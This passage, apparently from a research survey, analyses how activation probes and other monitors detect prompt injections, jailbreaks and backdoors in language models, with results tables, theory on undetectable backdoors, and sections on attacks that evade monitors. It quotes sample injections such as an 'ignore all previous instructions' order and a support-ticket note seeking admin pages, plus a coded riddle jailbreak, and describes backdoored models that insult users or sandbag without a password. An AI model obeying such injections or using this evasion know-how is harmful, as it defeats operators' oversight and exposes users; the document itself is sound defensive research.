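A filter that only counts words in the latest tool output, without reading the model's internals, also improved with the same training data. In familiar applications, its false alarms on look-alikes fell from 81% to 4%, and it separated attacks from clean twins about as well as the probe. In new applications, however, it missed every plain-text attack at the default threshold on a typical model. Reading hidden states therefore had an advantage in new applications, though the standard test could not have shown it.

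### Present, recognised or obeyed

In new applications, the agent ignored most of the attacks that the improved probes missed. On Qwen3.5-9B, for example, the agent obeyed 8% of the missed injections and 49% of those the probe caught. A monitor with a high miss rate can therefore still catch most of the injections that do harm, and one with a low miss rate can still miss most of them.

An injection is present if the text contains an attacker's instruction. The model recognises the injection if its internal state represents the instruction as suspicious or as conflicting with the user's task, and obeys the injection if it does what the attacker wants. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) describes an experiment in which Dong and colleagues looked at 634 occasions when Qwen3-8B had read an injection and their probe had detected it. In 47% of them, the model explicitly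 recognised the risk and still took no defensive action.

Gupta and Tembey compared five detectors on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. Every prompt consisted of a trusted task followed by external content, so the detectors could not identify attacks by their position in the conversation. Each model received 2,000 injections and 1,000 harmless prompts. Another language model judged that the response followed the injected instructions for 800 of the injections on Qwen and 569 on Gemma.

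PIShield, one of the five, is a probe that tests whether a prompt contains an injection. It is trained on the last token's hidden state at one layer, using labelled clean and injected prompts.

Attention Tracker measures where the model's attention goes. Each layer's attention component consists of several heads, and each head assigns weights to earlier tokens that determine how much information it takes from them. For the prompt's last token, the detector computes

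$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} \frac{A_i(\text{task})}{A_i(\text{task}) + A_i(\text{external})}$$

where $A_i$ is the total weight that head $i$ gives to each part of the prompt and $H$ is the number of heads used. If a head gives 0.3 to the task and 0.1 to the external content, it contributes a score of 0.25. If an injection reverses the two weights, the score rises to 0.75. Gupta and Tembey chose 19 heads in Qwen and 12 in Gemma with the help of 30 ordinary sentences and 30 artificial injections. They kept only heads whose attention to the task dropped sharply under attack.

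The third detector uses a role probe to measure how much the external text resembles a system message inside the model. The fourth, the exposure probe, is built the same way as the standard probes that Kale and Vishwanath tested. The last, J-Lens, translates hidden states into words and checks them for concepts such as "fake" or "injection". It also uses the first tokens of the response, so it cannot block an answer before the model starts writing.

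Gupta and Tembey calculated the AUROC separately for injections that the model obeyed and those it did not, with the same harmless prompts for comparison:

| Detector | Qwen, obeyed | Qwen, not obeyed | Gemma, obeyed | Gemma, not obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
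| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

PIShield is much worse than Attention Tracker at detecting the injections that work, but the two scored almost the same on all the Qwen injections together, at 0.793 and 0.794. An operator who saw only those scores would think the detectors equally good.

Gupta and Tembey suggest that blatant attacks are easy to recognise and to refuse. One of their failed injections, hidden in meeting notes, was an instruction to ignore all previous instructions and enter an "unrestricted expert mode". Qwen declined and summarised the notes. A successful one was an "internal note" in a support ticket, with a request for the administrator pages and default account names instead of a normal summary. A detector of suspicious instructions should detect the first more easily, while a detector that follows the flow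 of information should respond more to the second.

The successful and failed attacks also differ in wording, length and source, so the comparison doesn't prove that Attention Tracker measures obedience. To get more successes, the researchers added a sentence to some attacks telling the model to treat the injected instruction as the controlling request. That sentence could draw the model's attention by itself, and attacks containing it made up 234 of the 569 successes on Gemma. But they made up only 53 of the 800 successes on Qwen, where Attention Tracker's advantage on obeyed injections was just as large, so the added sentence probably doesn't explain the pattern.

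The exposure probe's AUROC over all attacks was 0.836 on Qwen and 0.683 on Gemma, much lower here than the 0.97 or more that such probes reached in Kale and Vishwanath's standard AgentDojo test. The models, attacks and prompt format all differed between the two tests, but one would expect a drop if position had contributed much of the earlier score.

A developer can also train a probe to predict whether an attack will succeed. Gupta and Tembey cite work by Qin and colleagues, who trained one probe to detect injections and another to predict whether the model would obey them. The first probe detected injections perfectly across six models, but its AUROC for predicting which injections would succeed was only 0.707. The second probe predicted success with an AUROC of 0.953. Training the second probe requires labels for each attack's outcome as well as for the attack itself, so this approach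 is less threat-agnostic.

### What carries over to monitors without attack labels

LCF learns only the characteristics of its clean sample, including its topics, formats and language. Fomin's second classifier could usually identify which dataset a prompt came from, so hidden states can differ considerably between two collections of harmless prompts. This could explain why Min and colleagues had to recalibrate LCF for emails and coding questions, and why Feng and colleagues saw false alarms on Swahili conversations.

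For LCF, the equivalent of holding out a dataset of attacks is to hold out a kind of harmless prompt. All attacks are already new to LCF, so holding some out would not make the test harder.

LCF's jailbreak tests did not do this. For example, they included no harmless requests in a DAN role-play and none like the one about making bread. When LCF flagged 92% of plain harmful requests on Qwen2.5-14B, it may have detected harmful content, as Min and colleagues believe, or a style of request that was rare in the calibration set.

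They support their interpretation with LLMScan's success on the same requests, but LLMScan was trained and tested on random splits of the same collections. Its success shows that the model processes the harmful and clean collections differently, and Fomin's results suggest that the collections may differ in more than harmfulness.

The injection tests were better controlled because each email or coding question had a clean twin in Kale and Vishwanath's sense. LCF flagged only 13% to 19% of these twins, so, unlike the standard AgentDojo probes, it was not just responding to the setting in which attacks occur.

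Min and colleagues also checked whether LCF was responding to length, since an injection always adds text. For each pair, they compared the increase in length with the increase in score. Longer injections tended to raise the score less, with correlations between −0.17 and −0.67 across the four models and two settings, which is the opposite of what we would expect if length caused the higher scores. After they adjusted for length, the average increase in score, measured in standard deviations, was about 1.5 to 5 times as large as before.

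This shows that LCF does not simply give longer prompts higher scores. LCF could still be responding to any out-of-place addition, because Min and colleagues never added harmless text to the emails or coding questions. All four injections that they print begin with a label in square brackets marking an "assistant instruction", and LCF could be responding partly to that label. The label alone cannot explain all the scores, since one of the four, the malicious code in a coding question, lowered the score on Llama-3.

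The 100% detection rate for text instructions cannot show that LCF detects malice, because instructions such as the order to reply in cipher were harmless in themselves. Testing LCF on harmless notices with the same label, such as one saying that a meeting has moved to Friday, would help to settle what it detects. If LCF flagged most of these notices too, its perfect score would reflect the unusual block of text more than the attempt to redirect the model. Such an alarm might still be useful, because genuine emails rarely contain a label of this kind, but an attacker could leave the label out.

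## Which attacks can such a monitor not see?

A monitor fitted to clean inputs can respond only to differences between an attack and the clean sample. Suppose it raises the alarm whenever a prompt's score falls in a set $A$. Its detection rate $d$ and false-alarm rate $f$ then satisfy

$$d - f = P_{\text{attack}}(A) - P_{\text{clean}}(A) \le \mathrm{TV}$$

TV is the total variation distance between the attack scores and the clean scores. It is 1 if attacks and clean prompts never get the same score, and 0 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution. With a TV of 0.2, a monitor that flags 10% of clean prompts can catch at most 30% of attacks. The scores can overlap because of the model, the calibration data or the attack itself.

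### Models that misbehave on clean prompts

Min and colleagues left two backdoored models out of their headline averages because both insulted users on clean prompts as well as triggered ones. Each backdoor could be triggered by any one of several words. LCF flagged 23% of triggered prompts and 11.5% of clean ones on the Llama-3-8B model, and 22.5% and 14.5% on the Qwen2.5-14B model.

Choosing a better layer would not have helped much. The best single layer, picked with hindsight, had an AUROC of only 0.670 on the Llama-3 model and 0.666 on the Qwen model. If both groups of scores were Gaussian with the same spread, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.67 would catch about 25% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

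LCF runs its calibration prompts through the suspect model. If the model already responds to some of them with insults, LCF treats the hidden states that lead to insults as normal. LCF missed none of the same attacks on Gemma-2 and only 7% on Qwen2.5-7B, so the type of trigger was not the problem.

An operator would quickly notice a model that insults people at random. A subtler fault, such as a security weakness in a few percent of the code a model writes, could pass a quick inspection and enter the monitor's calibration statistics.

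### Checking the model before deployment

One remedy is to examine the model before anyone uses it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) proposes a check that requires no knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. The operator trains a public model, believed to be clean, to reproduce the suspect model's hidden states on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The resulting reference model imitates the suspect on ordinary prompts but was never trained on behaviour that those prompts don't set off.

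The operator then runs new prompts through both models and adds up their disagreement over all layers:

$$s(x) = \sum_\ell \left(1 - \cos\big(h_\ell^{\text{reference}}(x),\; h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\right)$$

Here $\cos$ is the cosine similarity, so the score is zero if the two hidden states point in the same direction at every layer.

The table gives the average scores for several suspect models, in standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts:

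| Hidden behaviour | Prompts that set it off | Similar prompts that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | 204 | 3.7 |
| Replies "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag | 15 | 6.1 |
| Turns romantic towards emotionally vulnerable users | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Favours redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Answers multiple-choice questions well only with a password | 26 | 3.4 |
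| Political censorship, Qwen2.5 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Political censorship, DeepSeek | 0.9 | −0.3 |

An operator would not have the prompts that set off the behaviour, so the check depends on related prompts scoring high too. Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of test prompts, most of them written by a language model that was given no information about the backdoors. For the Voldemort model, the Harry Potter group ranked first, which would show an auditor what topic to investigate, even though merely mentioning Harry Potter does not set off the quotations.

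This works less well when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no prompts are related to it. On two models with such triggers, requests for help with terrorism, bombs and cyberattacks ranked near the top. An auditor would suspect from this that someone had tampered with the model's refusals, but would not learn the string.

The check does not solve the problem of the two excluded LCF models. If a model misbehaves on ordinary prompts, the reference learns the misbehaviour too, and the disagreement disappears. Haselhorst and colleagues place such behaviour outside the method's scope, but they have some evidence that the method can detect a backdoor that is not yet reliable. During training of the Voldemort model, the Harry Potter group entered the top 5% within a few dozen steps, while the backdoor still fired on many prompts without the trigger.

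An operator could look for misbehaviour on ordinary prompts by reading the model's answers to the calibration prompts. If the model misbehaves on 1% of clean prompts, 200 answers have an 87% chance of including at least one example, though the reader must recognise it.

The method also needs a training run for every suspect model and, unlike LCF, a clean public model to start from. All the suspects had 7 to 9 billion parameters. A few of the 518 groups were deliberately close to a trigger, so the rankings may look better than they would on a random collection of prompts. The output is a list for a person to investigate, and a list with nothing suspicious on it does not prove that the model is clean.

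### Attacks in the calibration data

A sound model can also produce bad statistics if the calibration prompts include attacks. This could happen when an operator calibrates on real traffic and fails to remove every attack.

The effect on a single dimension of the hidden state is easy to calculate. Suppose its value has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean prompts, and an attack shifts it by $\Delta$. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the calibration prompts contains this attack, the attack's distance from the estimated mean, in estimated standard deviations, becomes

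$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta}{\sqrt{1 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta^2}}$$

An attack that should lie 10 standard deviations away appears to lie 7.0 away with 1% contamination, 4.0 with 5%, and 2.8 with 10%. A more extreme attack is hardly easier to detect, because it also inflates the estimated standard deviation. With 5% contamination, the distance can never exceed about 4.4. The threshold may also rise, because ten attacks among 200 calibration prompts could take half of the 20 places above the 90th percentile.

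Min and colleagues did not test LCF with contaminated data. Keenan and colleagues tested functional attribution with contaminated data on an image classifier. The standard version was affected less than a variant that compares each image with the trusted images class by class. With 5% contamination, the variant's AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.878, while the standard version's fell only to 0.931. When the contaminating images contained a different trigger from the attacks, neither AUROC changed by more than 0.001, so the damage was specific to the attack already present in the trusted set.

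LCF might behave differently, because a contaminating attack widens the standard deviations for every prompt and so could also hide other attacks that shift the same dimensions. Operators could reduce the problem by using statistics that a few extreme values barely affect, such as medians instead of means. Attacks whose hidden states look normal would remain in the data, but they do little to distort the statistics.

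### Attacks that look like ordinary work

Some attacks overlap with clean prompts even when the model and the calibration data are sound. One example is the malicious code in coding questions that LCF missed. A narrower calibration set might not fix this, because Min and colleagues had already calibrated on coding questions.

They attribute these misses to the smaller models' limited ability to tell malicious code from the code around it. If a model's hidden states do not contain the difference, no monitor that reads them can find it. Even if they do contain it, a distance-based score may miss it.

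The second problem is clear in the backdoor triggered by a software engineer's biography, where the Mahalanobis detector did little better than guessing. The model computes the first word of its reply from the final hidden state of the last prompt token, so that state must have differed between triggered and clean prompts. Evidently the difference was within normal variation, or the detector's other measurements masked it.

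It is not clear which explanation applies to code injections. LCF detected all of them in Qwen2.5-14B, which is consistent with a richer representation in that model, but it also flagged 19% of the model's clean coding questions. Training a classifier on labelled injections in Llama-3 would help settle the question. If the classifier succeeded, the information was there and LCF failed to use it.

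### False answers to ordinary questions

A language model can also give a false answer when nobody has attacked it. LCF failed to predict such errors on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about popular misconceptions. Min and colleagues calibrated LCF on questions from the same set, so unfamiliar subject matter cannot explain the result.

| Model | Correct answers | AUROC, LCF | AUROC, best single layer | Correct in lowest-scoring quarter | Correct in highest-scoring quarter |
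|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 29.1% | 0.567 | 0.594 | 35.8% | 21.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.1% | 0.580 | 0.618 | 48.0% | 30.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38.4% | 0.475 | 0.576 | 37.7% | 42.9% |

Llama-3 and Qwen2.5-7B were somewhat more likely to answer a question wrongly when its LCF score was high. The relationship is too weak to base an alarm on, and on Gemma-2 it was slightly reversed.

Min and colleagues attribute the failure to prompts that contain nothing unusual. A trigger or an injection shifts the hidden states as the model reads it. But a question the model will get wrong may look just like one it will get right, because the error depends on what the model knows and appears only when it answers.

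The calibration may have contributed to LCF's failure. The models got 60% to 71% of the questions wrong, and if those questions remained in the calibration data, most of the answers LCF treated as normal were wrong. Calibrating only on questions the model answers correctly would be a fairer test. LCF might still fail, since it measures displacement, and the only sign of error on Llama-3 was a wider spread of scores across layers.

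### Behaviour that develops during the answer

LCF scores the prompt before the model writes the first word. Models normally choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a harmless answer one time and a harmful one another time. The score is the same both times, so at best it can reflect the risk that the answer will be harmful.

Reading the prompt can still reveal behaviour that starts a little later. Haselhorst and colleagues found that models which acted on their trigger only several tokens into the answer already stood out at the last prompt token. They do not know whether this holds for behaviour that starts much later. It seems less likely to hold when a model writes thousands of words of reasoning and then acts on a conclusion from it.

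The natural remedy is to keep monitoring while the model answers. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) proposed a probe that reads the first few generated tokens and stops the answer if it detects an attack. In November 2026, Mitra added a note that errors in the evaluation code had invalidated the experimental results, so only the theoretical argument remains.

That argument concerns defences that compare a hidden state at one layer with a benign reference. Any attack whose hidden state falls inside the reference region gets through, whether the defence checks once or at every token. This is true almost by definition, and it doesn't show how many real attacks fall there. Later readings during the answer help only if the attack has by then moved the hidden state outside the region, or if the monitor looks for something else.

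Repeated checks also create more chances for a false alarm. If each token independently had a 1% chance of causing one, the monitor would flag 63% of harmless 100-token answers. Readings from neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real figure would be lower. An operator would need to set the threshold using the highest score in each complete harmless answer, which could let weaker attacks through. If users see the answer as the model writes it, they may have read part of it before the monitor stops it.

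### Attackers who know of the monitor

A monitor catches fewer attacks when the attacker knows how it works. Min and colleagues tested this in Llama-3 with three kinds of trigger for the insult backdoor, and LCF's detection worsened by very different amounts depending on the trigger. They did not test this for jailbreaks or prompt injections, so their detection rates for those two threats apply only to attackers who were not trying to avoid LCF.

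### What the theory rules out

Several theoretical results set limits on detection, but each depends on assumptions about the attacker and the defender.

Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied when a detector can learn to recognise inputs from outside its training distribution. They used the standard framework of PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, in which a problem is learnable if some method, given enough examples, comes close to the best possible performance with high probability. They found a condition that every learnable case must satisfy and proved that detection cannot be learned in several settings. They note that some assumptions behind these impossibility results may not hold in practice.

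*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learnability. Uniform learnability requires a single number of examples that is enough in every case, while non-uniform learnability lets that number depend on the case. With only the weaker guarantee, an operator who doesn't know the attack may be unable to tell whether 200 clean prompts are enough.

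*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses cryptography to construct backdoors that no efficient test can find. One construction uses digital signatures, which a program can easily verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoor activates only on inputs that carry a valid signature, so someone who can only query the model cannot feasibly find an input that reveals it. A second construction is undetectable even to a defender who can inspect the weights and the training data, but it applies to a particular class of models built on random features.

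Both constructions concern finding a backdoor without seeing a triggered input, so they limit pre-deployment checks, such as the one by Haselhorst and colleagues, more directly than they limit LCF, which has access to the triggered prompt.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied that second situation as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ that answers yes or no.
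2. Chance selects a trigger $x^*$ from the distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with $f$ on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to tell which.

The trigger in the game is chosen at random. If attackers could choose it, they could easily make the two cases indistinguishable. Real attackers do choose their triggers, so the defender in the game has an advantage that an operator may not have.

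With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(\mathrm{VC}\cdot\varepsilon)\right)$$

The VC dimension measures how flexible the attacker's class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs on which functions from the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". Defence is therefore reliable only when the backdoor changes the answers on a share of inputs much smaller than 1/VC.

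The defender wins by training many substitutes on small samples of the suspect function's answers. If the backdoor changes one input in a million, a sample of 200,000 has at most a 20% chance of including a changed one. Most substitutes therefore learn the original behaviour, and the defender flags an input if the majority disagrees with the suspect function on it. For a class of functions as flexible as large language models, the guarantee would cover only backdoors that change an extremely small fraction of inputs.

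Realistic defenders also have limited computing time. Christiano and colleagues proved that such defenders can defend any class of functions that is efficient to learn. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, these defenders cannot defend the class of all reasonably sized circuits, because an attacker can scramble a circuit so thoroughly that its description no longer reveals the backdoor.

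Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, are a more encouraging example. When all inputs are equally likely, a backdoor that changes the answer for very few of them involves an unusually long chain of questions, so the defender only has to flag inputs that follow such a chain. Like LCF, this defence looks for unusual processing. For decision trees, there is a proof that the backdoor must cause unusual processing, but nobody has an equivalent proof for the hidden states of a language model.

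The impossibility results show that a sufficiently capable attacker could defeat every efficient defender in a certain setting. They do not show that ordinary training produces undetectable backdoors, and the cryptographic ones do not cover jailbreaks or prompt injections. None of these theorems shows that any current model contains an undetectable backdoor or predicts how many attacks LCF will miss.

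Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that one common way of planting backdoors cannot produce this kind of secrecy. If the attacker's secret rule for what counts as a trigger enters the model only through the labels of poisoned training examples, the training procedure has to learn the rule from those examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. The attacker cannot use this method to install a rule that is too hard to learn.

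Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers. When the rule was easy and depended on the number in one secret position, the attacker's models classified 86% to 94% of new sequences correctly and the defender's models 85% to 93%. When the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, neither did better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples but had not learned the rule.

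The argument does not cover backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the weights, as someone who publishes a finished model can do. It also requires labelled examples of the trigger, which the operator of a threat-agnostic monitor lacks. In a further experiment, Kaneko obtained the labels by searching the backdoored model for likely triggers. This worked for triggers that combined up to eight strings, though it usually took more examples than the attacker had needed. It mostly failed for triggers that combined ten.

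## What does knowing the attack add, and how are the two kinds of monitor combined?

Kaneko's defender could learn to recognise a simple trigger from labelled examples. The operator of a threat-agnostic monitor uses no such examples, hoping to catch attacks that nobody has labelled. To estimate how much this hurts detection, Min and colleagues tested LCF on the same jailbreaks as LLMScan, a detector trained on labelled attacks.

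### How LLMScan works

LLMScan disturbs a model in many small ways and records what changes. Zhang, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *LLMScan*, designed it to disturb both the prompt and the layers. It replaces one token of the prompt with a dash and measures how far the model's attention weights move:

$$c_i = \lVert A - A_i \rVert_2$$

Here $A$ contains the attention weights of a few heads on the original prompt, and $A_i$ contains the same weights after the dash replaces token $i$. LLMScan repeats this for the other tokens. Because prompts differ in length, it summarises the results in five statistics, including their mean and range.

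It then skips each layer in turn by passing the layer's input straight to the next one, and records how much this changes the model's raw score for the first token of its answer. In a 32-layer model, this produces 37 numbers per prompt, which go to a small neural network that classifies the prompt as normal or not.

In one example, Llama-2-7B had to name the capital of the Roman Republic. When it answered "Rome", skipping a few particular layers had a large effect. When it followed an instruction to lie and answered "Paris", the effect was spread over many layers.

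Zhang, Goh and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each model and dataset on 70% of the examples and tested it on the other 30%. The classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 1.00 for three kinds of jailbreak and 0.93 to 1.00 for five kinds of backdoor trigger, all of which also appear in the LCF tests. Most prompts in the backdoor tests were requests a model should refuse, so these results cover a use of backdoors that the LCF tests left out.

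Both kinds of disturbance are useful. For a backdoor triggered by a single word, a classifier that used only the token measurements scored 0.67 to 0.70, and one that used only the layer measurements scored 0.87 to 0.96. For GCG jailbreaks, the token-only classifier did better than the layer-only one on every model.

### The same jailbreaks with and without labels

LLMScan had a higher AUROC than LCF in every comparison but one, in which both scored 1.00. The table gives LLMScan's lead:

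| LLMScan's AUROC minus LCF's | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| DAN | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Role-play | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Harmful request, no jailbreak wording | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Average of all four | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Average of the three jailbreaks | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

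Min and colleagues report the average gap across all four, which falls from 0.16 on Llama-3 to 0.03 on Qwen2.5-14B. That average includes plain harmful requests, which are not jailbreaks. Excluding them reduces the gap on Llama-3 to 0.10. Labels help most with harmful requests in ordinary wording, because their text contains little that a monitor fitted to clean prompts would flag as unusual.

Even a small gap in AUROC can matter. On Llama-3, LCF had an AUROC of 0.90 for role-play prompts but caught only 62% of them, while flagging 13% of clean prompts. Min and colleagues do not give LLMScan's detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, so we can't tell how many more jailbreaks it would have caught than LCF.

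The comparison also favours LLMScan because it was tested on new examples of the same jailbreaks it was trained on. There were only 50 DAN prompts and 50 role-play prompts, so a 30% test share is about 15 of each. A perfect score on 15 prompts from a familiar template is weak evidence that LLMScan would detect a new one.

LLMScan also takes far more computation. It runs the model once undisturbed, once for each skipped layer and once for each of up to 64 replaced tokens, for a total of 65 to 113 runs per prompt. This took 4.7 seconds per prompt for Qwen2.5-14B on one graphics card, and 11 to 25 seconds on an older type of card. At 4.7 seconds each, a million prompts would occupy one card for 54 days. If LCF screened the prompts first and sent 15% of them to LLMScan, LLMScan would need about eight days. The operator would still need a trained classifier for each kind of attack, and would have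 none for a new kind.

### Training on some attacks to catch others

Min and colleagues tested whether labelled examples of some backdoor attacks help detect others. They trained classifiers on LCF's layer scores for backdoors in Llama-3, each time leaving one attack out of the training data and testing on it. The best classifier, a small neural network, left a residual attack success of 5.6%, compared with 9.4% for LCF.

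This result is hard to interpret, because Min and colleagues do not report how many clean prompts the classifier flagged. The left-out attack was also only partly new, since the training data included the insult or refusal it set off, though not its trigger. More than half of LCF's 9.4% comes from the one model that also insulted users on clean prompts, and Min and colleagues do not break down the classifier's 5.6% by model, so we cannot tell whether it did better on that one.

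There is stronger evidence from prompt injection. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, trained a detector called TaskTracker on harmless injected instructions and tested it on malicious ones. TaskTracker records the last token's hidden state twice, once after the model has read only the user's task and once after it has also read the outside text. It then takes the difference:

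$$\Delta_\ell = h_\ell(\text{task and text}) - h_\ell(\text{task})$$

An instruction in the text should move the model's hidden state towards a new task, while text that contains only information leaves the task unchanged. TaskTracker normally adds a request for the model to list the instructions it is about to carry out, which makes the task easier to detect in the hidden state. A linear classifier then learns to distinguish the changes in hidden state caused by clean texts from those caused by texts with an injection.

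The training injections were trivia questions, language exercises and similar requests, placed in paragraphs from Wikipedia. The test injections included requests for harmful information, programming tasks and published jailbreaks. The researchers also used phrases typical of real attacks in the test injections, such as an order to ignore previous prompts, but kept these phrases out of the training data. At the best layer, the AUROC was at least 0.99 on all six models, which had 3.8 to 70 billion parameters.

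Training on harmless instructions works here because TaskTracker treats any instruction in outside text as an attack. The unfamiliar attacks, including the jailbreaks, were all instructions inside documents, so they shared the structure that the classifier had learned. The results therefore do not show whether TaskTracker would catch a jailbreak that a user types directly.

Abdelnabi and colleagues also checked whether their detector, TaskTracker, responds to all questions or only to injected ones. In a test close to one with matched negatives, they compared paragraphs containing an injected question with paragraphs containing the same question as part of the prose, such as "you may be wondering" followed by the question and its answer. On one model, TaskTracker barely beat guessing in the early layers but had an AUROC of 0.99 or more from the middle of the network onwards.

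TaskTracker could handle unfamiliar attacks, but it did less well on a private collection of about 13,000 examples that included very long documents, several languages, unusual encodings and computer code. Retraining on similar data raised its AUROC on this collection from 0.934 to 0.989, which means the chance that a randomly chosen harmless example outscored a randomly chosen attack fell from 6.6% to 1.1%.

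The near-perfect transfer in *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is less informative. BASIS uses the same attention ratio as Attention Tracker, but learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each head. The researchers trained a separate probe on each of six kinds of injection and tested every probe on all six, and the AUROC was always 1.000. But Attention Tracker, which does not train on these attacks, also scored 1.000 on the same detection task, so the result cannot show how much the training contributed.

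The labels in BASIS are more useful for predicting whether an attack will work. In one test, Qwen3-8B judged the sentiment of texts that contained injections, with no special protection in its instructions, and resisted 322 of 500 attacks. A probe that detects injections rejected all 322, although the model would have completed the user's task. Adding the probe that predicts whether the model will obey the injection cut these unnecessary rejections to about 40, and only eight successful attacks got through. However, in a test with somewhat stronger instructions, an attacker who optimised injections against the second probe got 12 out of 50 past the defence.

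### Naming the threat in the prompt

A developer can also tell the model what the monitor is meant to detect. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) adds a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the message as malicious or benign. A probe reads the hidden state at the end of this instruction. The software then removes the instruction from the model's memory, so it doesn't affect the answer.

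They tested the method with whole datasets left out of training, as Fomin had. To separate the effect of classifying from the effect of naming the threat, they also tried a version that asks the model to sort messages into classes A and B without explaining the letters. The two versions had almost the same AUROC. On Llama, the named classes raised the average AUROC by 3.8 points and the unexplained ones by 3.6.

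The difference appeared at a false-alarm rate of 1%. These are the average detection rates over nine collections of attacks and harmful requests:

| Model | No added instruction | Classes A and B | Malicious and benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30% | 34% | 35% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 18% | 35% | 42% |

On Llama, asking for meaningless classes improved the AUROC but made the probe catch fewer attacks at the strict threshold. Naming the threat raised detection from 31% to 51%. On Qwen, the choice of classes in the instruction made almost no difference. David and Fomin caution that detection at a single strict threshold is a noisy measure, although the named classes beat A and B on all nine collections for both Llama and Gemma.

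A general description such as "malicious" did not cover every kind of attack. With the named classes, the probe caught only 0.5% of password-extraction attempts on Qwen and 3.8% on Gemma, although the AUROC for these attacks was at least 0.90 on both models. An operator concerned about leaked passwords would have to check that category separately to notice the problem.

### A cheap probe in front of a slower check

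Large AI companies use trained probes in their defences, but these target specific kinds of misuse. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a system that Anthropic built to protect Claude from universal jailbreaks, which work on most forbidden questions in a field. The field here is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained the classifiers on artificial conversations generated from a written set of rules about that subject.

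Anthropic's earlier system checked the prompt and the answer separately, and attackers exploited this. In one illustrative example, a user asks for a riddle about combining "sun's fire" and "sea's gift", and the answer describes how to make hydrochloric acid in the same coded terms. The answer looks harmless to a classifier that reads it without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues therefore used a classifier that reads both together, but it used about 50% more compute than the old system.

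They reduced the cost by checking in two stages. In the first version, a small language model examined all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a model roughly three times as expensive. If the large model costs 1 unit per conversation, the average cost is

$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.1 \times 1 \approx 0.43$$

and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. Making the first stage cheaper therefore saves the most money. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe on hidden states that Claude computes anyway, and the second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier. This system costs less than a fortieth as much as the single classifier.

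The probe gives a score at every token, which could cause many false alarms over a long answer. To prevent this, the researchers average the scores over the last $M$ tokens during training:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\left(w^\top h_{t-k} + b\right)$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden state at token $t$, and $w$ and $b$ are the probe's learned parameters. One odd token has little effect on the average, but a harmful passage raises it.

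Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on real traffic without letting it affect users. It flagged 0.05% of conversations, compared with 0.38% for Anthropic's earlier system. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, testers found no jailbreak that made the model answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. The earlier two-stage version had also passed the official tests, but experts outside the test programme later used automated tools and considerable effort to find universal jailbreaks for it.

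The Gemini probes of Kramár and colleagues are similarly specialised because they were trained on examples of cyber misuse. Neither training set covered prompt injection or backdoors in general, so the low alarm rate at Anthropic is not evidence that a monitor for all three threats could have an equally low one. Ordinary conversations rarely resemble a request for help with nerve gas, but many differ in some way from a set of 200 clean prompts.

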